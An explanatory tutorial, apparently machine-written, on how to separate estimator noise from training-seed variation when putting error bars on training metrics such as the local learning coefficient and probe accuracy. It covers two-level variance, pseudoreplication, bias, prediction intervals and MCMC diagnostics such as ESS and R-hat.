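# Separating estimator noise from seed-to-seed variation in error bars on training metrics

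## What is measured during training, and why repeated measurements differ

An error bar is a range around a measured number that shows how much the number could have varied. Researchers who study how neural networks learn put error bars on the quantities they track during training. They estimate many of these quantities from random samples, so measuring the same trained network twice gives slightly different numbers. Training the network again from scratch also changes the number, because it produces a different network. A "±" on a graph can stand for either kind of variation, and the two support different claims.

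### Runs, checkpoints and metric curves

A neural network computes its output from an input and a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and changes them in many small steps. Each step uses a small batch of examples to lower the loss, a number that grows with the errors in the network's predictions. Training also involves other random choices, such as the order of the data. The computer generates all the random choices, including the initial weights, from a single number, the training seed, so the same seed gives the same choices. A run is one complete training from one training seed. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one step of a run. A metric curve plots the value of a metric at every checkpoint against the training step.

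Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, plotted such curves for two small transformers (the type of network behind current language models). One had about 3 million weights and learned from text; the other had about 50,000 and learned to solve regression problems. They used the flat places in the curve to divide training into stages, then repeated the training with five seeds that differed in initial weights and batch order. All five text runs went through the same first four stages, but the last stage broke up further in only three of them. The curves alone are not enough to tell whether this was a real difference between the networks or measurement noise, because Hoogland and colleagues warn that their metric is noisy late in training.

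### The local learning coefficient

Their metric was the local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics about models in which many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Take a checkpoint $w^*$ at the bottom of a valley in the loss, and consider all the nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the checkpoint's by less than a small tolerance $\epsilon$. They fill some volume $V(\epsilon)$. Lowering the tolerance shrinks the volume, and the LLC, written $\lambda$, is the exponent of the shrinkage:

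$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda} \quad \text{for small } \epsilon,$$

apart from a logarithmic factor that appears in some cases.

With two weights and the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the low-loss region is a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Its area is $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. With the loss $(w_1 + w_2)^2$, an example from *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026), one weight can rise while the other falls by the same amount without changing the loss. The low-loss region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. When the loss is a sum of separate terms, one per direction, each direction in which it rises quadratically adds 1/2 to $\lambda$, each direction in which it rises as the fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing.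 The coefficients of these terms change how steeply the loss rises but don't affect $\lambda$. The LLC is therefore roughly half the number of directions that the loss constrains. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, also interpret $\lambda$ as roughly the number of additional bits needed to halve an already small error.

Nobody can compute that volume directly for a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from how much the loss rises, on average, when the weights move at random near the checkpoint:

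$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\bar L - L_n(w^*)\big), \qquad \bar L = \frac{L_n(w_1) + \dots + L_n(w_T)}{T}.$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss averaged over $n$ training examples, $w_1, \dots, w_T$ are random weight settings near the checkpoint, $\bar L$ is their average loss, and $\beta$ is an "inverse temperature", which Lau and colleagues set to $1/\log n$. The random settings should follow a probability distribution proportional to

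$$\exp\left\{-n\beta L_n(w) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w - w^*\rVert^2\right\},$$

which favours low loss and, through the localisation strength $\gamma$, closeness to the checkpoint.

To see why this works, suppose that the loss rises as $\tfrac12 h w^2$ at distance $w$ from the checkpoint along a single direction, ignoring $\gamma$ for now. The average squared distance is then $1/(n\beta h)$, so the loss rises by $1/(2n\beta)$ on average, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2. The steepness $h$ cancels because the random settings stay closer to the checkpoint in steeper directions, which exactly offsets the faster rise in loss. If the loss rises as the fourth power of $w$ instead, the same calculation gives 1/4.

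The random settings come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a method due to Welling and Teh, in *Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2011). They showed that ordinary training steps with the right amount of added noise turn into samples from the intended distribution as the step size shrinks. One SGLD step changes the weights by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{2}\Big(-n\beta\,\nabla L_m(w) + \gamma\,(w^* - w)\Big) + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } \eta,$$

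where $L_m$ is the loss on a random batch of $m$ examples and $\eta$ is the step size. In words: move slightly downhill on this batch, move slightly back toward the checkpoint, and then give every weight a random push. The pushes keep driving the weights up the sides of the valley, and the rest of the step keeps bringing them down again.

One such random walk is a chain, and each recorded point on it is a draw. A separate number, the sampler seed, fixes the batches and the pushes. At each checkpoint of the regression model, Hoogland and colleagues ran ten chains of 5,000 steps, dropped the first 1,000 steps of each and averaged over the rest. Two chains that start from the same checkpoint with different sampler seeds get different batches and pushes, so their averages differ, even when every diagnostic of chain health shows no problem.

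### Probes

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to read some property from a network's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The network's own weights stay fixed. Ji and colleagues fitted linear probes to the activations of Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion weights, to recover quantities such as the distance back to the last unmatched opening bracket in a text. Because the target was a number, they scored the probe by the share of the target's variation it explained. When the target is a category, such as which kind of bracket must close next, the natural score is accuracy, the share of examples on which the probe picks the right category.

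Either score has to be computed on held-out examples, which were not used to fit the probe, because a probe with enough parameters can memorise its training examples and score well on them even if the activations contain nothing useful. High held-out accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the network uses it. Testing whether the network uses it requires removing the information and checking whether the predictions change.

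Probe accuracy also varies even when the network is unchanged. Fitting on a different sample of examples gives a slightly different probe, and a different test set gives a slightly different score. One repeat of the measurement, with a new fitting sample and a new test set, plays the same role below as one chain does for the LLC.

### Standard deviation and standard error

The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it has the same units as the metric. It describes how widely individual measurements scatter.

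The standard error of an average is the standard deviation that the average would have across many repeats of the whole study. The sum of $k$ independent measurements, each with standard deviation $\sigma$, has variance $k\sigma^2$, because variances of independent quantities add. Dividing the sum by $k$ gives the average and divides the variance by $k^2$, which leaves a variance of $\sigma^2/k$ and a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{k}$. Taking more measurements makes the standard error smaller but leaves the standard deviation of the individual measurements about the same.

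LLC estimates, for example, would show some scatter even with a perfect sampler. If the loss is quadratic in 1,000 directions and flat in all the others, and we again ignore $\gamma$, the scaled rise in loss at a single draw has a mean of 500, the correct LLC, and a standard deviation of about 22. An average over 100 independent draws would have a standard error of about 2.2. Draws from a real chain are not independent, because each is one small step from the one before, so the standard error is usually larger.

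Published work uses both the standard deviation and the standard error across chains. Hoogland and colleagues plotted the standard deviation over their ten chains behind the regression model's LLC curve. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which estimates a related quantity with the same kind of sampler, reports the mean over independent chains with a standard error computed across chains. Both calculations need only one trained network. Hoogland and colleagues also write in the plot's caption that the standard deviation "over different seeds is only 4.2", without specifying the kind of seed. The preceding sentence is about repeated SGLD estimations, so they probably meant sampler seeds, but a reader could easily take the number as the variation between training runs.

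### A model with two levels

A little notation prevents that confusion. Write $y_{sc}$ for the estimate from chain $c$ of run $s$, all at the same training step, and split it up as

$$y_{sc} = \mu + a_s + e_{sc}.$$

The sum $\mu + a_s$ is run $s$'s noise-free value, the average that infinitely many chains from its checkpoint would give under the same sampler settings. The mean of this value over all possible training seeds is $\mu$, so $a_s$ is the run's deviation from that mean. The variance of $a_s$ is the seed variance, $\sigma_s^2$. The term $e_{sc}$ is the difference between one chain's estimate and its run's noise-free value. It averages zero within every run, and its variance, $\sigma_w^2$, is the estimator noise.

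Now train $S$ runs, start $C$ chains from each and average all $SC$ estimates into a grand mean $\bar y$. The law of total variance gives the variance of that mean. For any quantity $Y$ whose distribution depends on some other random quantity $A$,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid A]\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid A)\big].$$

Let $A$ be the set of runs. Once the runs are given, the chain errors average to zero, so the expected value of $\bar y$ is $\mu$ plus the average of the $S$ run effects. Over independent training seeds, that has variance $\sigma_s^2/S$. With the runs still given, only the chain errors vary. There are $SC$ of them, independent of one another, and their average has variance $\sigma_w^2/(SC)$. Adding the two parts gives

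$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{SC}.$$

If some runs are noisier to measure than others, the formula still holds with $\sigma_w^2$ as the average over runs. However, the measurement errors must be independent between runs. Reusing the same sampler seeds for every run, or scoring every run's probe on the same test set, can introduce shared errors that do not average out as the number of runs grows.

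The number of chains $C$ divides only $\sigma_w^2$. All the chains of a run start from the same checkpoint and share the same $a_s$, so averaging more of them gives a more accurate value for that network only. If the five networks in a study happen to lie above the typical run, their average stays too high however many chains each gets, because only more training runs add new values of $a_s$.

Suppose the standard deviation is 3 between runs and 6 between chains, so that $\sigma_s^2 = 9$ and $\sigma_w^2 = 36$. The mean over five runs with four chains each then has a variance of $9/5 + 36/20 = 3.6$, a standard error of 1.9. Using sixteen chains per run lowers the variance to 2.25, but no number of chains can bring it below 1.8. Ten runs with four chains each also reach 1.8, with 40 chains in all. *Dead-Direction Signatures* (2026) repeats at both levels, using four chains for each LLC estimate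 and sweeps of 5 and 30 seeds. For a mean over 30 runs with four chains each, the formula divides the variance between runs by 30 and the variance between chains by 120.

### Noise and bias

Everything so far concerns scatter around $\mu$, and $\mu$ need not be the true average LLC. The difference between what an estimator gives on average and the true value is its bias. Writing $b$ for the bias, the expected squared error of the grand mean is

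$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{SC} + b^2.$$

More runs shrink the seed variance and the estimator noise, more chains shrink the estimator noise alone, and neither touches $b$.

The localisation strength $\gamma$ produces a bias that one can calculate. With $\gamma$ back in the distribution, a quadratic direction of steepness $h$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h + \gamma}$$

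to the estimate, a formula that Ji and colleagues give in an equivalent form. If $\gamma$ happens to equal $n\beta h$, the contribution is 1/4, just what a fourth-power direction would add without localisation. A thousand chains would agree on 1/4 to several decimal places. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the effect in practice: for the same trained model, the LLC estimate changed in proportion to the logarithm of $\gamma$. The true coefficient does not depend on the sampler's settings at all, as *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong* points out, so most of those estimates have to be off.

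Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on Pythia-1B with settings from a standard software library, for five components and the full model at four checkpoints, using two chains in each of the 24 cases. Depending on the settings, between 21 and 24 of the LLC estimates were negative. With the smaller of the two step sizes, the medians were −172 and −544 at the two inverse temperatures. A negative LLC would mean that the low-loss region grows as the tolerance shrinks, which is impossible. The random steps had moved the weights by about three times the weights' typical size, while the gradient steps fitted the model to the batch, and the average loss fell below the checkpoint's own. Running more chains would have reduced the noise in these estimates without correcting this error.

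Low noise also doesn't imply low bias. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, tested five samplers on deep linear networks, which are simple enough that the true LLC can be derived mathematically. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but consistently too low at the most degenerate ones, where the weights have the most freedom to change without raising the loss much. Two adaptive versions of SGLD gave less scattered estimates at typical minima, but these were systematically too high. Outside special cases like deep linear networks, the true LLC is unknown. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, say they cannot guarantee the accuracy of their LLC values for transformers, though they have reason to trust how the estimates rank parts of the network.

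Probe measurements are biased when the probe is fitted on few examples. A probe fitted on 200 examples will usually do worse than one fitted on 20,000. Averaging over many fits on 200 examples gives a precise estimate of how well a 200-example probe does, but it doesn't remove this bias.

A bias that is the same for every network cancels when we subtract one network's score from another's, which is a good reason to keep the sampler settings and the size of the probe's training set fixed throughout a study. Hitchcock and Hoogland's results suggest that the LLC's bias changes with the degeneracy of the minimum, so it does not always cancel. If two runs end at minima of different degeneracy, $a_s$ includes the difference in bias as well as the real difference between the networks, and the two-level model counts both as seed variance.

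## Choosing what the error bar should describe

The same LLC estimates can support a claim about one checkpoint, about the average network that a training procedure produces, or about the next network that someone trains with it. Each claim has its own error bar. The table gives invented LLC estimates that I use as the worked example from here on. They come from five runs of one training procedure, with training seeds A to E, and four independent chains per run, all started from that run's final checkpoint.

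| Training seed | Chain 1 | Chain 2 | Chain 3 | Chain 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 35 | 41 | 39 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 42 | 48 | 44 | 46 |
| C | 48 | 40 | 40 | 44 | 43 |
| D | 55 | 45 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| E | 47 | 37 | 42 | 42 | 42 |

The grand mean is 44. The number after the "±" could be 4.2, 3.5, 2.1, 1.58 or 1.08, depending on the calculation. The arithmetic would be the same if the columns instead held four repeats of a probe measurement.

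### The value at one checkpoint

Suppose the claim is that the network from seed A has a value of about 40 under these sampler settings. The network is fixed, so the uncertainty comes only from its chains. The four chains' estimates differ from their mean by 5, −5, 1 and −1, and the squares of these deviations sum to 52. Dividing by 3 gives a variance of 17.3 and a standard deviation of 4.2, which is about how far a single chain's estimate typically is from the network's noise-free value. (The divisor is one less than the number of values because deviations from a sample's own mean come out slightly too small.) The average of the four chains has a smaller standard error of 4.2/√4 = 2.1.

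A 95% confidence interval, a range that would contain the true value in 95% of repetitions of the study, extends a multiple of the standard error on either side of the estimate. The multiplier is 1.96 if the values are normally distributed and their standard deviation is known. A standard deviation estimated from a few values is itself uncertain, so Student's t-distribution gives a larger multiplier: 3.18 for four values, 2.78 for five and 2.09 for twenty. For seed A, the interval is 40 ± 6.6.

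Running more chains would narrow that interval as far as compute allows. The interval is enough for anyone studying one particular released network, but it doesn't describe what seed B would give, however narrow it gets.

### The average over runs

Now suppose the claim is that this training procedure produces networks with an average value of about 44. The evidence is five networks, so the calculation starts from the five run means. Their standard deviation is 3.5 and their standard error is 3.5/√5 = 1.58. The 95% half-width is 2.78 × 1.58 = 4.39, so the interval runs from 39.6 to 48.4.

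The variance of a run mean is $\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_w^2/4$, and the scatter of the five means already reflects both parts, so this standard error needs no separate term for chain noise. Subtracting $\sigma_w^2/4$ is necessary only to estimate $\sigma_s^2$ separately.

The error bar for a training procedure can be much larger than the error bar for one trained network. *Projected Distillation* (2026) describes a method for training language models on minimally corrected versions of their own wrong answers. Three runs that differed only in training seed scored 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 on a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Sampling new answers from one fixed network typically changed scores on the larger test sets by about 0.006. Some of the paper's tables give the standard error over repeated evaluations of a single network, and others give it over the three training seeds. The paper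 explains that only the second kind bears on claims about the method.

With three runs, even the right error bar may be of little use. The three scores have a mean of 0.58 with a standard error of 0.14, and the t-distribution's multiplier for three values is 4.30, so the 95% interval is 0.58 ± 0.59. It extends from just below 0 to 1.17, although accuracy must lie between 0 and 1. The t-distribution also assumes roughly normal scores, which is hard to believe with one run so far below the other two. I would take the interval as a sign that three runs like these provide little information about the average, rather than as a literal range.

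A bar across training seeds also covers only what the seed changed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the seed set the starting values of the small trainable matrices added to a language model, and the order of the training data. The text corpus, the number of steps and the other settings stayed the same. The usual error bar for the 1,000-question benchmark is ±3.4 percentage points, which describes how much the score would move with a different draw of questions. Variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, so some of the differences between recipes that the project had reported were too small to distinguish from a change of seed.

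### The value of one new run

The interval from 39.6 to 48.4 is for the average over runs, so a single run can fall outside it. Seed D, one of the five runs behind the interval, does so with a mean of 49. A reader who trains one network with the same procedure, runs four chains on it and gets 51 could mistake that for a failure to replicate the original result.

The relevant range for a single new run is a prediction interval. Write $v = \sigma_s^2 + \sigma_w^2/C$ for the variance of one run's mean over $C$ chains. The new run's score differs from $\mu$ with variance $v$, and the grand mean of the $S$ earlier runs differs from $\mu$ with variance $v/S$. The new run is independent of the earlier ones, so the two variances add:

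$$\operatorname{Var}(y_{\text{new}} - \bar y) = v\left(1 + \frac{1}{S}\right).$$

We estimate $v$ as 12.5 from the five run means. The standard deviation of the difference is therefore $\sqrt{12.5 \times 1.2} = 3.87$, and multiplying by 2.78 gives a half-width of 10.8. A new run with four chains should land between about 33 and 55, so a result of 51 is within the expected range.

Adding runs narrows the interval for the average much more than the interval for a new run. With 30 runs and the same standard deviation of 3.5 between run means, the half-width for the average would fall from 4.39 to 1.3. The half-width for a new run would fall only to 7.4, and no number of runs would bring it below 6.9, because the new run has its own deviation and chain noise. The calculation assumes that the new run gets four chains like the others. The interval would need to be wider for a score from a single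 chain and narrower for the new network's noise-free value.

Prediction intervals depend more heavily than confidence intervals on the assumption that results are normally distributed across runs. Averaging several runs tends to make the distribution of the mean closer to normal, but a prediction interval covers a single new run, where there is no averaging. Five runs are too few to check the shape of the distribution.

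### Why twenty chains are not twenty runs

The remaining bar, 1.08, comes from putting all twenty estimates in one list. Their standard deviation is 4.81, and 4.81/√20 = 1.08. With the multiplier for twenty values, the 95% half-width is 2.25, about half the correct 4.39. Based on the scatter of the five run means, the interval 44 ± 2.25 has a confidence level of about 77%, not 95%.

Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, named this mistake pseudoreplication, which means testing a hypothesis against a kind of variation that doesn't match it. One of his examples asks whether maple leaves rot at different rates at depths of 1 metre and 10 metres in a lake. If an experimenter sinks eight bags of leaves at one spot at each depth, a significant difference between the two sets of bags shows that the two spots differ, but two spots at the same depth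 might differ just as much. Hurlbert regards the bags as measuring instruments and the spots as the things to replicate. Here, chains correspond to the bags, runs to the spots, and the training procedure to the depth.

*Experimental Designs for Preclinical Neuroscience Experiments* defines the experimental unit as the smallest entity that can independently receive a treatment, which helps identify the right unit in less obvious cases. The number of such units is the sample size. A researcher can train two runs with different learning rates, but can't give two chains from the same checkpoint different training. So the run is the unit, and the example has a sample size of five.

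Taking more measurements per unit makes the mistake worse. Hurlbert imagines a field whose two halves have true densities of 52 and 50 beetles per square metre, and a herbicide with no effect on beetles. An ecologist sprays one half and compares samples from the two. A test at the 5% level finds a false effect 6% of the time with 3 samples per half, 42% with 100, and 88% with 300. The ecologist wrongly attributes a real difference between the halves to the herbicide. If the ecologist instead sprays randomly chosen small plots and counts each plot once, the false-positive rate stays at 5% for any number of plots. Similarly, running a thousand chains on each of two networks would almost guarantee a significant difference between them, even if their training procedures had the same effect.

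The two-level model gives the size of the error. Pooling treats the variance of the grand mean as roughly $(\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_w^2)/(SC)$, when it is really $(C\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_w^2)/(SC)$. The true variance is larger by a factor of

$$1 + (C-1)\rho, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_w^2}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of a single measurement's variance that comes from differences between runs. Pooling is harmless when each run has only one chain, or when $(C-1)\rho$ is far below 1. Even a small $\rho$ can matter when there are many chains. With $\rho = 0.05$ and 100 chains per run, the factor is about 6.

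How much pooling matters therefore depends on the metric. Reveron-Fonseca (2026), in *Memory or a Clock?*, trained small game-playing agents from 30 seeds with each of two architectures and evaluated every trained agent three more times. For a yes-or-no verdict on whether an agent had learned the task, 76% of the variance was evaluation noise, which leaves $\rho = 0.24$. Treating three evaluations of each agent as three separate agents would make the standard error about 18% too small. In *Projected Distillation*, nearly all the variance lies between runs, so the same pooling would make the standard error too small by a factor of about √3, or 42%.

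If the claim concerns only these five networks, the chains are the only source of uncertainty, and repeated measurements of the same network count as independent. The average variance within a run is 16, so the standard error for the mean of the five networks is √(16/20) = 0.89. *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* makes the same distinction for mice, where repeated measurements on one mouse can raise the rate of false positives if the experiment is about a population larger than that mouse. The pooled figure of 1.08 is too large for a claim about these five networks because the standard deviation of the pooled list includes the differences between them. It is also too small for the claim about the procedure.

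Chains from one checkpoint share the same $a_s$, and the variance formula follows from that, whether or not we call the problem pseudoreplication. Schank, in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?*, argues that the whole concern about pseudoreplication rests on misunderstandings of statistical independence and hypothesis testing. The formula doesn't depend on whether that argument is right in ecology.

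Hurlbert recommends averaging the measurements within each unit and analysing one number per unit. Some researchers instead test whether their units differ and pool the measurements if the test finds no significant difference. He objects that two plots in a field are never identical, so a non-significant result mostly reflects a small number of samples. The same caution applies to networks trained from different seeds. Averaging within each seed also prevents seeds with more chains from getting more weight in the mean. If seed D had 40 chains with the same mean of 49, and the other seeds kept their four, the pooled mean would rise from 44 to 47.2, although D is one network out of five.

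### Reading a published caption

Hurlbert also discusses studies that run no test but plot standard errors from within a single unit and then treat the gap between bars as evidence of a treatment effect. For variation within a unit he prefers the standard deviation, which is less likely to mislead. Hoogland and colleagues follow that practice with the band behind their regression model's LLC curve. Their caption tells readers to expect large bars across chains and much lower variance between SGLD estimations, and the 4.2 "over different seeds", an average over training, is its example of the lower variance. (The match with seed A's 4.2 is a coincidence.)

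The two statements are consistent because the curve plots the average of ten chains, while the band describes a single chain. Averaging ten independent chains divides the standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2. If 4.2 is the standard deviation between repeated ten-chain estimates of the same checkpoint, single chains should have a standard deviation of about 13. In that case, 4.2 is already the standard error of a plotted point, so dividing it by √10 again would be a mistake.

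That reading takes "seeds" to mean sampler seeds, as the caption's preceding sentence suggests. An earlier part of the same appendices also uses "variable seeds" for changes in the sampler's random numbers. But the next subsection uses "seeds" for the five training runs, and notes that the regression model's curves vary little between them. If 4.2 referred to those runs, it would combine training-seed variance with the noise left after averaging ten chains, and the standard error of the five-run mean would be 4.2/√5 = 1.9. The context favours sampler seeds, but the wording is ambiguous.

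If 4.2 describes variation across sampler seeds, it can be used as a rough scale for judging changes within this one run. The LLC estimate rises by 149 in the second stage of training, far more than the noise. In the last stage it rises by 3.56, which is less than 4.2, although any errors that two checkpoints share would cancel when one estimate is subtracted from the other. The evidence on whether another training run would show the same stages comes instead from the curves for the five training seeds.

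## Measuring the sampling noise of a complexity estimate within one run

Each entry in the table for seeds A to E is the average of hundreds or thousands of draws from one chain. The calculations so far took those averages as given. Computing an average with a correct error bar takes several steps, and some problems that can arise along the way don't show up in the error bar.

A model with exact answers makes the steps easier to follow. Take again the loss that is quadratic in 1,000 directions and flat in all the others, which has an LLC of 500. Let the 1,000 directions be equally steep, ignore $\gamma$, and compute every gradient on all the training data, so that the random pushes are the only noise. One SGLD step then multiplies the displacement from the checkpoint in each direction by

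$$a = 1 - \frac{\eta k}{2}, \qquad k = n\beta h,$$

and adds a push of variance $\eta$. As before, $h$ is the steepness. A step size with $\eta k = 0.05$ gives $a = 0.975$.

### From draws to a chain average

The chain starts at the checkpoint, where the loss has not yet risen, so the earliest draws are too low. After $s$ steps the average squared displacement in one direction is $\eta(1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots + a^{2(s-1)})$, which is a fraction $1 - a^{2s}$ of its eventual level. In the example, it reaches 92% of that level after 50 steps and 99.4% after 100. The first job is to discard these early steps, called the burn-in. Including them in an average over the first 1,000 steps would lower the estimate by about 10.

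In a real network, $a$ is not known in advance and differs between directions, so the usual way to judge whether the chains have settled is to look at the trace, a plot of the recorded loss against the step number, with all the chains from one checkpoint on the same axes. Healthy traces climb and then level off into a band. Flat directions have an $a$ close to 1 and settle last, so a trace can climb steeply at first and then creep upward for thousands of steps. Comparing the average over the first half of the retained draws with the average over the second half helps to catch a creep that is too slow to see. The trace also makes it easy to spot spikes, sudden moves to a new level and non-numerical values, which are easy to miss in an average.

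The LLC estimate subtracts the checkpoint's own loss from the average loss over the chain's retained draws. Hitchcock and Hoogland compute the checkpoint's loss on the chain's first minibatch rather than on the whole dataset. Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, losses on single examples have a standard deviation of 1, and a batch holds 400 examples. The batch loss then has a standard deviation of 0.05. With $\beta = 1/\log n$, the multiplier $n\beta$ is 1,086, so this subtraction contributes an error of about 54 to the LLC estimate. The error is the same for every draw in the chain, so running the chain longer doesn't reduce it. Computing the checkpoint's loss once on all the data removes it.

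### Autocorrelation and effective sample size

Successive draws are not independent, and their autocorrelation at lag $t$, written $r_t$, is the correlation between draws $t$ steps apart. To see what it does to the error of an average, take $T$ retained draws, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of their sum is the sum of the covariances over all pairs of draws. Each draw paired with itself contributes $\sigma^2$. At lag $t$ there are $T - t$ pairs, each counted twice, which contribute $2(T-t)\sigma^2 r_t$. Dividing by $T^2$ gives the variance of the average:

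$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left[1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right) r_t\right] \approx \frac{\sigma^2 A}{T}, \qquad A = 1 + 2\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} r_t.$$

The approximation holds when the chain is much longer than the lags at which $r_t$ matters. The number $A$ is the autocorrelation time, roughly the number of steps that provide as much information as one independent draw. Dividing the number of draws by it gives the effective sample size, $\text{ESS} = T/A$. The standard error of the chain average, usually called the Monte Carlo standard error, is therefore

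$$\text{MCSE} = \frac{\text{SD}}{\sqrt{\text{ESS}}},$$

where SD is the standard deviation of the individual draws.

In the example, the displacement in each direction has correlation $a^t$ at lag $t$, and its square, which determines the loss, has correlation $a^{2t}$. The sum is a geometric series, so

$$A = \frac{1 + a^2}{1 - a^2} = 39.5.$$

A thousand retained draws have an ESS of 25. Their standard deviation is about 22, the same as for the perfect sampler, so the Monte Carlo standard error is 4.5. Treating the thousand draws as independent would give 0.7, which is about six times too small.

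Software has to estimate the autocorrelations from the draws. The estimates at long lags are mostly noise, so the software cuts off the sum. This works well when the chain is many times longer than $A$, but fails badly for short chains. If correlations last for 200 steps, a chain of 60 draws covers only a small part of the range it would eventually cover. The software measures deviations from the chain's own average, so it can underestimate the standard deviation and the autocorrelation time, and therefore the standard error.

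### Comparing two standard errors

Independent chains provide a second estimate of the same noise without requiring autocorrelations to be calculated. Suppose four chains in the example, each with 1,000 retained draws, average 503, 511, 508 and 500. Their standard deviation is 4.9, close to the 4.5 from the ESS calculation for a single chain. The overall mean is 505.5, and its standard error is $4.9/\sqrt{4} = 2.5$ from the scatter between chains and $4.5/\sqrt{4} = 2.2$ from the ESS.

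The comparison can only be rough. A standard deviation estimated from four normally distributed values falls between about 0.27 and 1.77 times the true one in 95% of cases, and with two chains the range is far wider. With four chains, a factor of 1.5 between the two standard errors is therefore not evidence of a problem. A factor of 5 usually means something is wrong, and which one is larger gives a clue to the cause.

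If the chain averages scatter much more than expected from the ESS, each chain is missing some of the variation. The chains may be too short, as with the 60 draws, or they may have stayed in separate regions. One chain may have drifted away, which will be visible in the trace. Hitchcock and Hoogland's subtraction would also cause excess scatter if each chain began with a different minibatch, because the resulting error is constant within a chain but varies between chains.

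If the chain averages scatter much less than the ESS predicts, the chains probably share something they should not, such as random numbers or a common trend. For example, four chains that all climb steadily from 480 to 520 have almost the same average, but the climb creates a very long autocorrelation within each chain, so the ESS is tiny and the Monte Carlo standard error is large. This larger standard error is the better warning, but neither it nor the one computed from the scatter of the averages is valid, because the chains have not settled on any value.

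When the two agree, the scatter between chains is safer to report because it covers every source of randomness that differs from chain to chain, including those nobody thought to model. Its weakness is the small number of chains, which the t-distribution's multiplier accounts for; with only two chains, the multiplier is 12.7.

### R-hat

The standard summary of agreement between chains is R-hat. Write $W$ for the variance of the draws within a chain, averaged over chains, and $V$ for the variance of the chain averages. Then

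$$\hat R = \sqrt{\frac{T-1}{T} + \frac{V}{W}}.$$

The numerator of the underlying ratio estimates the variance of draws pooled from all the chains, and the denominator is the variance within a single chain. R-hat is close to 1 when every chain has explored the same distribution, because the two variances are then nearly equal. It rises above 1 when the chains sit at different levels, which makes $V$ large.

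For settled, independent chains, $V$ is about $W$ divided by the ESS of one chain, so R-hat is about $\sqrt{1 + 1/\text{ESS}}$. The four chains above have $V = 24.3$ and $W \approx 500$, which gives an R-hat of 1.02, and their combined ESS is about 100. In *Rank-Normalization, Folding, and Localization* (2021), Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues recommend an R-hat below 1.01 and a combined ESS of at least 400 for four chains. The only problem is that the chains are too short, and about 4,000 retained draws each would satisfy both conditions.

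Vehtari and colleagues also strengthened the diagnostic itself. Their version cuts every chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains, which detects a trend that all the chains share. Suppose the first halves of four long chains all average 490, the second halves all average 510, and the draws have a variance of 500 around these averages. The four whole-chain averages are all 500, and the ordinary R-hat is close to 1. The eight half-chain averages have a variance of 114, and R-hat becomes 1.11. Their version also replaces the draws by their ranks, which stops a few extreme values from inflating $W$ and hiding a disagreement between chains. "Folding", which replaces each draw by its distance from the median, detects chains that have the same centre but different spreads.

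When someone runs hundreds of short chains in parallel, each chain may contain only a few effective draws, so R-hat stays high even when the average over all the chains is precise. Margossian and colleagues developed nested R-hat for this case. It compares groups of chains, where the chains within a group share a starting point and each group has a different one. Averaging within a group removes most of the chain noise, so if the group averages still differ, the chains still depend on where they started.

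Both diagnostics work best when the chains start from widely scattered points, but LLC chains normally all start from the checkpoint. Chains that have barely moved from a shared starting point agree simply because they started together, and nested R-hat would have only one group, with no other to compare it with. Agreement is much more informative when each chain starts from a different random point around the checkpoint.

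### A calibrated sampler on Pythia-1B

Ji and colleagues followed nearly all of this procedure in one of their two sampling campaigns on Pythia-1B. They measured each of the model's 144 attention heads and feed-forward blocks on both synthetic bracket strings and natural text containing brackets. Their loss was the divergence between the checkpoint's predictions and the altered network's, which makes the checkpoint an exact minimum.

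Their sampler used a Metropolis accept-or-reject rule rather than SGLD. At each step it shrank the current displacement by a fixed factor, added a new random displacement, and computed the loss of the proposed weights on all the inputs. If the loss had fallen, the chain moved to the proposed weights. If the loss had risen by $\Delta$, the chain moved with probability $e^{-\tau\Delta}$, where $\tau$ corresponds to $n\beta$, and otherwise stayed where it was. This rule makes the chain's long-run distribution exactly the intended one for any step size, but it requires a pass over all the inputs at every step.

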